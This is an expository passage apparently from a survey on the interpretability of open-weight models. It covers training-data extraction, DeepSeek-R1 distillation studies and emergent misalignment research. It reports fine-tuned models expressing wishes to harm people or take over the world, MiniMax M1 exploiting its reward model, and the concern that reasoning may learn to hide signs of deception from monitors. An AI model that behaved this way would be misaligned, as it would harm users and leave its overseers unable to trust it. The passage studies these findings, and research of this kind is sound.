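Models also reproduce some of their training data when they generate text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (*Extracting alignment data in open models*, 2025) had OLMo 2 13B generate a million samples and searched its 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. They found almost no repetition when they compared the texts character by character, but at least ten times as much when they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

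One generated sample was an arithmetic question with the same numbers and worked solution as a training example, but different wrong answer choices. Its similarity to the training example was 0.70 by characters and 0.99 by meaning. The model almost certainly learned this question from the data. Other cases are less clear, because a model that has learned a common type of exam question can write a new one that resembles many old ones. Barbero and colleagues chose the threshold for a match, 0.95, by reading and judging examples themselves.

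They also found repetition after reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5 7B that an outside team trained on public questions, repeated some of those questions word for word. This was unexpected because reinforcement learning rewards the model's answers and doesn't directly train it to write the questions. For some questions, the probability of the model writing them rose from 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵ after this training. The comparison with the base model matters because Qwen could have memorised the questions during pretraining.

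Barbero and colleagues could confirm all these matches only because the post-training data of both models is public. They also sampled Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and got a worked solution to a mathematics problem and a plausible question about a Python error. Both look like post-training data, but nobody outside Alibaba can search for the originals.

The method also can't show that an example was absent from the training data. Some OLMo 2 training examples had no close match among a million samples. The partial-prompt test on Qwen2.5-Math has the same limit. Repetition doesn't reliably identify the training stage an example came from, either. OLMo 2 was much more likely to repeat a fine-tuning example if similar texts also appeared in its pretraining or midtraining data, so an example repeated by a weight-only model could come from any of these stages.

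### What developers write about their training

Developers know what they trained on, so a developer's plain statement can settle questions that analysis of the weights can't. Alibaba's statement that it put instruction data into Qwen2's pretraining is stronger evidence than any analysis of Qwen's vocabulary. Developers' reports are also almost the only source for claims that something was absent from the training data. When OpenAI writes that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's pretraining data, outsiders can test how much the model knows about the subject, but not how much the filter missed.

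A developer's silence is harder to interpret. One example is training that affects a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Safety researchers read this reasoning for signs of deception or cheating, and if a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model might learn to leave such signs out. Developers disclose very different amounts about this:

- DeepSeek reports that, in the last stage of training R1, the reward model for harmlessness saw the reasoning as well as the answer, while the one for helpfulness saw only the answer.
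- MiniMax states that it trained the reasoning of its M1 model against a reward model, and that M1 learned to exploit the reward model's preference for longer text.
- Alibaba describes removing guesswork and contradictory reasoning from Qwen3's supervised fine-tuning data, but doesn't make clear whether later preference training covered the reasoning.

If a researcher finds that Qwen3's reasoning omits something its activations represent, she therefore can't tell whether preference training caused the omission. For R1, she at least knows that one reward model could have caused it.

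European law will require somewhat more disclosure. Article 53 of the EU AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, have until August 2027 to comply.

In the European Commission's template for the summary, providers name the main public datasets they used, list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, and state whether they trained on user data or on the output of AI models. They report the amount of text only in broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A listed domain would show that the developer collected text from that site, but a particular benchmark problem may have been filtered out. The developer may also have scraped domains that are not listed, since the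 list leaves out the other 90%.

The entry on AI-generated data would help more in explaining why base models refuse, because it would show whether the developer deliberately used other models' output. But the template doesn't require a breakdown by training stage, so a researcher still couldn't tell whether that output was in the pretraining data or only in the post-training data.

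## DeepSeek-R1 distilled models: comparing kinds of reasoning training

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. With 671 billion parameters, it is too large for most interpretability experiments, but DeepSeek also released six smaller models. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had written, a technique called distillation.

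These models look like a natural experiment because DeepSeek describes only one stage of training between the base and distilled versions, supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples. An unknown number of stages separate the base and chat versions of Gemma 2. The starting weights are also public, and the change in behaviour is large. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) measured 27.8% on MATH-500 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 79.8% for the distilled version in an early version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

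DeepSeek's model card gives these starting points, along with scores on the 2024 AIME competition:

| Distilled model | Starting model | Type of starting model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics base | 28.9% |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics base | 55.5% |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | General base | 50.4% |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General base | 69.7% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General base | 72.6% |
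| 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 70.0% |

The distilled models therefore differ in starting point as well as size. The two smallest started from weights that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics and had probably trained on MATH-500, and the largest started from a model that Meta had already post-trained. Comparing the 1.5B with the 14B would mix the effects of size and starting point.

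Other sources disagree with DeepSeek about some of the starting models. NVIDIA's page for the 8B names Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, names a "Qwen2.5-Math-14B" for the 14B. DeepSeek's licence note lists "Llama3.1-8B-Base" for the 8B, and it is the more reliable source because DeepSeek trained the model. A researcher who used the Instruct version as her reference would mistake the absence of Meta's post-training for an effect of distillation. She could check which model is the parent by comparing weights, since the distilled model should be closer to its true parent than to the other candidate.

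DeepSeek's model card offers the weights of all six models for download but no dataset of R1's reasoning traces. Outsiders therefore don't know which questions R1 answered or how DeepSeek "curated" the 800,000 samples. They know what kind of training the models received, but can't examine the samples or repeat the training without some of them.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, but it isn't among the downloads on the model card. This version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 91.6% on MATH-500, against 72.6% and 94.3% for the distilled model. The two would be a nearly ideal pair for comparing the two kinds of training. Without the reinforcement-learning version, researchers have to use models that other teams trained by reinforcement learning on other data.

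### Backtracking in Llama 3.1 8B

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and reconsider, typically starting with a word such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied where the distilled Llama 8B got this habit, which they call backtracking. They collected 300 of its reasoning traces and had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran the same traces through the base model and the distilled model and computed a steering vector from each:

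v = mean(h | shortly before backtracking) − mean(h | all sentences)

Here h is the activation at layer 10 of 32. "Shortly before" means 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking begins, usually at the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from these positions worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself.

The two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's activations, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as when they added its own vector. Neither vector had this effect on the base model.

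The researchers tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the vector just raises the probability of words like "Wait", but its dot products with the output vectors of those words showed no such boost. The second was that any disturbance at layer 10 causes backtracking. Random noise made the distilled model say "Wait" more often while its text stayed coherent, but the backtracking vector had a much larger effect than noise or any of the other controls, which included vectors for other reasoning steps.

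The later layers of the Llama base model don't turn the backtracking direction into backtracking, whereas those of the Gemma and Qwen base models could already turn the chat model's refusal direction into refusals. Distillation therefore changed how the Llama network responds to the backtracking direction. Because DeepSeek describes only one training stage between the base and distilled models, a researcher can attribute the change to that stage without intermediate checkpoints. This is the main advantage of the distilled models over the Gemma pair.

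Ward and colleagues make the stronger claim that distillation "repurposed" the direction. This implies that the direction had another use in the base model, but they don't know what that was. They also computed the base model's vector while it read the distilled model's traces, which are text it might never write itself. So the result shows that the base model's activations reflect something in passages that lead up to a change of mind, but not that the model would use this when solving a problem. Their measure counts only two words, so it would miss any reconsidering the base model expressed in other words.

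The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It is active throughout the distilled model's text, often where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals act together. They studied one model and call their result an existence proof.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Most model diffing describes the differences between two models. Venhoff and colleagues use constructive diffing, which tries to build the better model out of the weaker one. They steer a base model while it solves a problem and measure how much of the reasoning model's advantage this recovers. If steering with a few directions recovers most of it, the base model must already be able to do most of what the reasoning model does.

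They start by sorting the reasoning model's sentences into types. The model answers 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and produces about 430,000 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers average the activations over its tokens, then train an SAE on the averages. The SAE has only 5 to 50 latents, compared with 73,728 in the Gemma crosscoder, and at most three can be active for a sentence. Training an SAE this small is more like clustering sentences than searching for every concept in the model. In the first version of the study, dictionaries of 10 to 20 latents represented the sentences reasonably well.

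Another language model then names each latent from example sentences. Typical names are "Arithmetic Computation", "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Self-Prompts". Some categories are not types of reasoning. The smallest model's ten include "Legal Findings and Conclusions", probably because MMLU-Pro has law questions.

When Venhoff and colleagues trained one of their small SAEs five times from different random starts, 93% of the latents matched on average, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. A person named its 15 categories without seeing the model's labels, and the names fully agreed with the labels for eight categories and partly agreed for six. The categories are therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that each corresponds to a separate mechanism.

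The next step is to find a steering vector for each category. In the final version of the study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, the procedure is:

1. The reasoning model answers 9,794 questions, mostly about mathematics and science, in at most 2,048 tokens each.
2. The base model reads these answers. At each token, the researchers check whether its own most probable next token differs from the one the reasoning model wrote.
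3. Where the two differ, the SAE assigns the position to a category c, based on the reasoning model's activation.
4. The researchers train one vector v for each category, together with a small network that sets the strength α. At these positions, they replace the base model's activation h with h + α(h, c) · v_c and adjust v and α so that the base model gives the reasoning model's token a higher probability.

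When solving a new problem, the base model generates text, which the reasoning model also processes. The SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model without changing its weights. Venhoff and colleagues call this combination a hybrid model. On average, it steers between 5% and 29% of the tokens, depending on the model pair and the benchmark.

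In one example, the hybrid had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. It first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17. The base model got the problem wrong on its own.

The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers:

gap recovery = (accuracy of hybrid − accuracy of base model) / (accuracy of reasoning model − accuracy of base model)

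If the base model solves 40% of the problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 30 points of the 40-point gap, or 75%. Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs. Four of the reasoning models are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, and four are R1 distilled models. The ninth is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose training they classify as a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

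| Reasoning models | Starting models | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Qwen2.5 base models of the same sizes | About 76% |
| R1 distilled 1.5B, 8B, 14B and 32B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B | 11% |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | About 20% |

The 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, because the four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hybrid recovered essentially nothing. This agrees with Ward and colleagues' finding that they could not make the same base model backtrack by steering.

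### The first version's 91%

In the first version of the study, from 2025, the hybrid recovered much more of the gap, up to 91%, while steering only 12% of the tokens. The abstract concludes that pretraining gives models most of their reasoning mechanisms and post-training teaches them when to use those mechanisms. The 91% came from QwQ-32B on MATH-500, where the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%. In the final version, the figure for the same pair is about 20%.

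The early result was already weaker than its headline figure of "up to 91%" suggested. That figure was the best of ten results, from five pairs on two benchmarks, and the distilled Llama recovered only 3.5% on MATH-500. The study also based its conclusion about reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, which the final version no longer counts as trained purely by reinforcement learning.

The first version's hybrid also used a general "bias vector", trained on randomly chosen text from the reasoning model to capture its overall style, such as writing in the first person. With this vector alone, the base model scored 76.8%, a gain of 13.4 points compared with 21 for the full hybrid, so almost two thirds of the gain did not depend on the categories. Choosing categories at random gave 77.8%, so choosing them correctly added 6.6 points. The claim that reasoning models mainly learn when to use their skills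 therefore rested on a fairly small part of a 23-point gap.

The reasoning model also influenced the wording. At each steered position, the researchers tried several steering strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. If different strengths made the base model continue with "so", "but" or "therefore", the hybrid used whichever was most probable under the reasoning model. This gave the hybrid some of the reasoning model's skill at carrying out a step, as well as its choice of step.

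In the final version, a small network sets the strength, and training uses only this network and the category vectors, without a bias vector. Venhoff and colleagues also changed the training questions and gave the base model a plainer prompt. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say which change lowered the result for QwQ-32B. But the measure fell from 91% to about 20% for the same two sets of weights, so it depends heavily on how researchers build the hybrid, and so do the new figures.

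The final version has better safeguards. None of the MATH-500 problems appear in its training questions, and the researchers choose among three sets of vectors on separate validation problems. A person also checked the language model's grading of the answers, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The result for Open-Reasoner-Zero is therefore better evidence for the original idea than the 91% was.

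### What distillation changed inside Qwen2.5-Math

Steering tests what a base model can be made to do, but doesn't describe how distillation changed its weights. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines this change in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the distilled model made from it. The method builds on the transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input.

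Hu and colleagues train a transcoder T on the difference between two MLPs. At each layer, they take the distilled model, put the base model's MLP back in, and add T:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_distilled(x)

T is called a transcoder adapter. Each of the 28 layers has one with 8,192 latents, about 229,000 in total. The adapters are trained to reproduce the distilled model's activations and next-token predictions, with the same kind of sparsity penalty as in an SAE. Unlike in a crosscoder, every latent represents a change that distillation made to an MLP.

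DeepSeek's traces were not an option as training text. Hu and colleagues used 50,000 traces from a public dataset that QwQ-32B had written. To see how much this substitution costs, they also retrained the MLPs directly on the same text, without any requirement that they be interpretable. The table shows how often each version's most probable next token differed from the distilled model's:

| Version | Disagreement with the distilled model |
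|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Distilled model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| The same, with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| The same, with retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

The adapters come close to the retrained MLPs. With them, the model gives answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovers 50% to 90% of its accuracy gain on four benchmarks. Without adapters, the distilled model with the base MLPs behaves much like the base model, giving short answers with hardly any hesitation. Changes to attention are therefore not enough to produce the reasoning style. The experiment doesn't show whether changes to the MLPs alone would be enough, because every version with adapters keeps the distilled model's attention.

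The researchers then had a language model sort 7,000 of the latents by the texts that activate them. About 48% looked like latents found in any language model, active on punctuation or common words. Another 37% were active on technical content in mathematics, science and code. Only 8.6% related directly to typical behaviours of reasoning models, such as reconsidering an assumption. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may work more by adding domain knowledge than by adding structures for reasoning.

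They call these counts a rough proxy. A count of latents doesn't measure their effect, and a few latents could matter more than thousands of others. The texts that activate a latent show when the new computation happens, but not what it does. A latent that is active on algebra might hold a fact about algebra, or it might make the model check its algebra more carefully. The texts were also reasoning transcripts, so latents had plenty of technical content to respond to.

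Hu and colleagues have more solid evidence about hesitation because they tested it by intervening. In one problem, the model had to find all number bases b above 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. It correctly found the bases, 21 and 49, and their sum, 70, and then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced which latents caused this word. Most of the influence came from latents that promote words of hesitation, and these drew on latents active only on the prompt's formatting tokens. The researchers found no meaningful influence from the answer, 70, and no latents that checked it, so in this case the model hesitated without any sign of having noticed a possible mistake.

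They then identified 4,812 latents that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" and 811 that respond to the prompt format, together 2.4% of the total. Removing both groups lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and shortened the average answer from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME. Adding only these latents to the model with the base MLPs raised the frequency of "wait" from almost zero to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens.

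The hesitation latents depend on few other adapter latents and take most of their remaining input from the base model's own computation. Hu and colleagues read this as evidence that distillation reuses what the base model already represents. The two studies suggest that distillation added a fairly small set of connections from existing representations to the word "Wait". But the studies examined different models, and the base model in Hu and colleagues' study was already specialised in mathematics.

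### Whether low recovery means new mechanisms

The contrast between 76% and 11% could mean that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the mechanisms it has, while supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning installs new ones. A good argument for this is that reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already writes at least occasionally, whereas distillation trains the model on text it might never have written. The failure to make base Llama backtrack fits this account. However, the two groups of models differ in many other ways, and several of these could lower the recovery for distilled models without any new mechanism.

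Gap recovery is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the gap between the base and reasoning models, and that gap can differ between the groups. Suppose a base model scores 60%, its reinforcement-learning version 70% and its distilled version 90%, and steering raises the base model to 67% in both cases. The hybrid has recovered 70% of the first gap and 23% of the second, even though it gained seven points each time. On AIME 2024, distillation improved Qwen2.5-32B much more than DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning did, so unequal gaps are likely. A small gap also makes the measure unstable. In the first version of the study, the distilled 1.5B model scored three points lower than its base model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so there was no gap to recover.

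Another difference is that distilled models copy their teacher's style, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning keep much of their base model's. This affects the vectors because they learn from every position where the base model would have chosen a different word, whether or not the word matters for the solution. For the distilled 14B on MATH-500, 82% of the steering went to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers", leaving about 1% for everything else, including calculation. For the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, most of it went to categories such as calculation, substitution and stepwise analysis. The vectors for the distilled 14B may therefore have learned mainly how R1 introduces a problem. If so, we can infer little from the low recovery about whether the base model can carry out the steps that follow.

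The 2,048-token limit on the training answers could make this worse. Hu and colleagues found that the distilled 7B wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 13,000 on the 2025 AIME. If the other distilled models write at similar length, many of the answers used to train the vectors were cut off before the later parts, where a model is more likely to check its result and change course.

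Distillation may also have taught the models facts. The large share of technical latents in the distilled Qwen makes this plausible. A handful of directions can't supply a theorem that the base model doesn't know, so new knowledge would lower the recovery just as new reasoning mechanisms would. To separate these causes, researchers would need DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, which would let them measure how much new mathematics the samples contain and check whether they include benchmark problems.

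The models also differ in size and base model. Llama is a base only for distilled models, and it has the lowest recovery. At 1.5B, the distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math, while the Open-Reasoner-Zero model started from the general Qwen2.5. All three kinds of training start from the same weights only at 32B. The comparison at that size is better evidence than the averages, but it covers one model of each kind, and the three teams used different data and different amounts of training.

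QwQ-32B doesn't settle the question. Its low recovery could mean that its supervised stage installed new mechanisms, which would fit the conclusion, but it could also reflect QwQ's long, hesitant style, which resembles R1's. Alibaba released the final weights but not the checkpoint between the two stages, so outsiders can't test the stages separately.

Finally, low recovery doesn't show that the base model lacks a mechanism, because the hybrid steers with a small number of vectors and would miss a mechanism that needs many directions or several layers. Hu and colleagues needed thousands of latents across 28 layers to account for hesitation alone. High recovery is more informative but not conclusive, because some of the recovered ability could come from training the vectors and the strength network on the reasoning model's answers rather than from the base model. For a model with 1,536 numbers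 per activation, the first layer of the strength network alone has almost 800,000 weights.

The results therefore support the claim that a few directions and good timing make up most of Open-Reasoner-Zero's advantage on these mathematics tests. The same method fails for the distilled models, but the results don't show why. Attributing the unexplained part of their advantage to "new mechanisms" would require ruling out other causes.

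Researchers could do some of this with existing models. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* is an open replica of the distilled 7B, trained from a slightly modified Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a public dataset of reasoning traces in mathematics, code and science. Researchers could remove all hesitation from the traces, or all problems that teach a particular theorem, then repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the recovery rises. They could also train the same base model by reinforcement learning on the same questions, which would remove the differences in starting model and subject matter. These experiments would show what distillation on known traces does to Qwen2.5-Math, but not what DeepSeek's own traces did.

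## Fine-tuning released weights on data the researcher chose

Researchers can avoid the problem of DeepSeek's missing traces by doing the fine-tuning themselves. They download released weights, train them further on a dataset they hold, and compare the model before and after. Both versions share whatever training Alibaba or Meta did earlier, so that training can't explain the difference by itself.

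### What the comparison identifies

Comparing the fine-tuned model only with the released one isn't quite enough, because almost any further training changes a model somewhat. Experimenters therefore usually train a second copy of the same weights W on a control dataset, which matches the dataset of interest in everything except the property they are studying. If m is a measurement such as the share of harmful answers, then:

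effect = m(W trained on the dataset) − m(W trained on the control dataset)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 23% of the time after training on bad medical advice and 0.4% after training on good medical advice. Both copies were trained on medical advice with the same settings, so the 22.6-point difference comes from the quality of the advice. No comparison of Google's two Gemma versions supports a causal claim this strong.

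The claim only covers these starting weights. Suppose one released model learned a lot about fictional villains in pretraining and another learned little. Fine-tuning on the same bad medical advice might make the first talk like a villain and the second only worse at medicine. A researcher who tested only one of them would be right that the advice caused the change, but she wouldn't know whether it created the behaviour or strengthened something already there. The undisclosed pretraining is the same in both copies of the model she compares, but it can still determine how much they differ.

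Early results suggested that strengthening is more common. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) summarises two 2024 studies. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly adjusts abilities a model already has, and Prakash and colleagues found that it enhances existing circuits.

### Insecure code and bad advice

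The best-known result from this design is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole. As Drake and Eberstadt (2026) explain in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, nothing in the answers mentions the flaw or any harmful intent. After this training, GPT-4o expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code.

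The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, which the model answers many times. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. However, the eight questions overstate the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked them afterwards because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on their 48 pre-registered questions was 6%.

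According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), broad misalignment did not arise after training on either of two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code presented as educational. Since the educational dataset also contains insecure code, the insecurity alone can't be responsible. The cause seems to be that the assistant gives someone bad code without a good reason.

Bad advice in plain language works better than code on small open-weight models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and trained control copies on good answers in the same field:

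| Starting model | Bad medical answers | Bad legal answers | Bad security answers | Highest rate in the three controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0% |

Each model gave 30 answers to each of the eight questions, 240 in total, so a rate of 0.4% is a single answer. Vetter and colleagues used only one random seed, but the gap between the misaligned models and the controls is too large to be noise.

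### A direction shared by some datasets

In 2025 Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets share an internal direction, which they computed as a difference of average activations. Adding the direction raised the rate of misaligned answers, and removing it lowered the rate. Directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, describes an SAE latent in GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona". In OpenAI's pretraining data, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters.

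These findings suggested that harmful fine-tuning brings out a bad character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. OpenAI could look up the texts that produced its latent because it has the pretraining corpus. Outsiders can find a similar latent in Llama or Qwen, but they can't look up the texts that produced it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the direction is general. The datasets Soligo and colleagues compared all consist of requests for advice, so the models might share a direction because their training data share a format. Li and colleagues therefore added insecure code, as well as odd aesthetic preferences ("I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos"), which also cause some misalignment. They also rewrote advice as code without changing its content, and compared the directions from models with the same starting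 weights:

| Starting model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

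Intervention results are consistent with the table. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. So a researcher who finds one misalignment direction in a released model can't assume it controls every kind of misalignment.

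Li and colleagues also show that the starting model partly determines where the misalignment appears. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the starting model's activation on each of 822 test prompts was from its average activation on the training prompts. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. But the starting models' answers show almost no such pattern (−0.07), so the spread of misalignment depends on both the new data and how the unseen pretraining arranged the model's activations.

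### Where the direction came from

Drake and Eberstadt also found the misalignment direction in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. A classifier built on it scored an AUC of about 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the base model's activations. When they took the direction from one fine-tuned Qwen and added it to another that shared only its pretraining, 2.8% of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They say the direction predates post-training but decline to call it inherited from pretraining in the strict sense, because Alibaba's corpus may contain text by other aligned models. The same uncertainty applies to refusal in base models.

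Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that could have produced the direction. They used SAEs to find latents that bad advice strengthens. When they steered with one of these latents in a copy of Gemma 3 27B trained on good answers, 62% of its answers were misaligned, a higher share than any fine-tuning had produced. They then ran a million web pages from Ai2's public Dolma 3 corpus through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated such latents. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion pieces.

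They tested these pages by fine-tuning models on them. Human-written pages, lightly cleaned up and paired with a matching question, did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages raised the rate to 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random pages produced a rate of only 4.0% in the same model, so the content of the pages contributes, but so does the question-and-answer format or the artificial wording.

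None of this shows that villain stories caused Gemma's latent to form. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they used a substitute corpus and that a page can activate a latent without having helped to form it. Testing this directly would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which they couldn't afford.

### Conditions under which the effect disappears

Even with the dataset fixed, the result depends on how the researcher trains the model. Most experiments use LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it keeps the released weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how many independent changes it can make. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B Instruct on the same insecure code with rank-32 LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts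 every weight. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. In a separate series of LoRA runs, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64.

Their explanation is that the easiest change for a correction with little freedom is to strengthen the existing misalignment direction, which happens to help with writing insecure code, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the narrow skill separately. Bad medical advice, however, produced about 22% misaligned answers under full fine-tuning. The misalignment direction also affects the two datasets differently. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from it during full fine-tuning on medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. The effect of insecure code on Qwen2.5 therefore can't be stated without the training method, and a defence that works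 for one dataset may increase misalignment for another.

The starting model matters just as much. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two chat models with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Llama 3.1 70B and two base models became misaligned with one seed, and the other seven models with neither. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.67), but the models also differ in developer and training data.

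Because Schreiber and Goldstein ran the training themselves, they could also save checkpoints. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before misalignment appeared, so stopping early usually avoided the misalignment.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that the apparent recovery was largely a side effect of differences in response length between the datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranked eight open-weight models and found susceptibilities spanning almost the full range of its scale. Two of the models also lost more than five percentage points of capability, which can lower their scores even if they didn't become any more malicious. A control dataset should therefore match the harmful one in length and format as well as subject, and researchers should test capability alongside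 alignment.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, more than 40% of the model's answers were misaligned. Researchers can at least search Olmo 3's pretraining data, which is public.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset also leaves a mark on how the model processes texts that have nothing to do with it. Minder and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Gemma crosscoder, measured this mark with 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. They ran each sample x through the original and the fine-tuned model, took the activations at the middle layer, and averaged the difference separately for each of the first five tokens:

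δ(j) = (1/10,000) · Σ [h_fine-tuned(x, j) − h_original(x, j)], for j = 1 to 5

Differences that depend on the text tend to cancel in the average, so δ(j) keeps what fine-tuning added to every text. For example, if the difference is (2, 1) on one text and (2, −1) on another, the average is (2, 0), which keeps the 2 that both texts share.

δ reveals the topic of the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning changed more than how the model handles that topic. Minder and colleagues read δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a short prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and records the word it outputs. For a Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered this model with δ and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it talked about tripling the risk and high-growth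 stocks.

They call the approach the Activation Difference Lens and tested it on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned with known training objectives. These were built from seven starting models. Twenty had learned made-up facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong instructions for baking a cake. Six had emergent misalignment, six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences.

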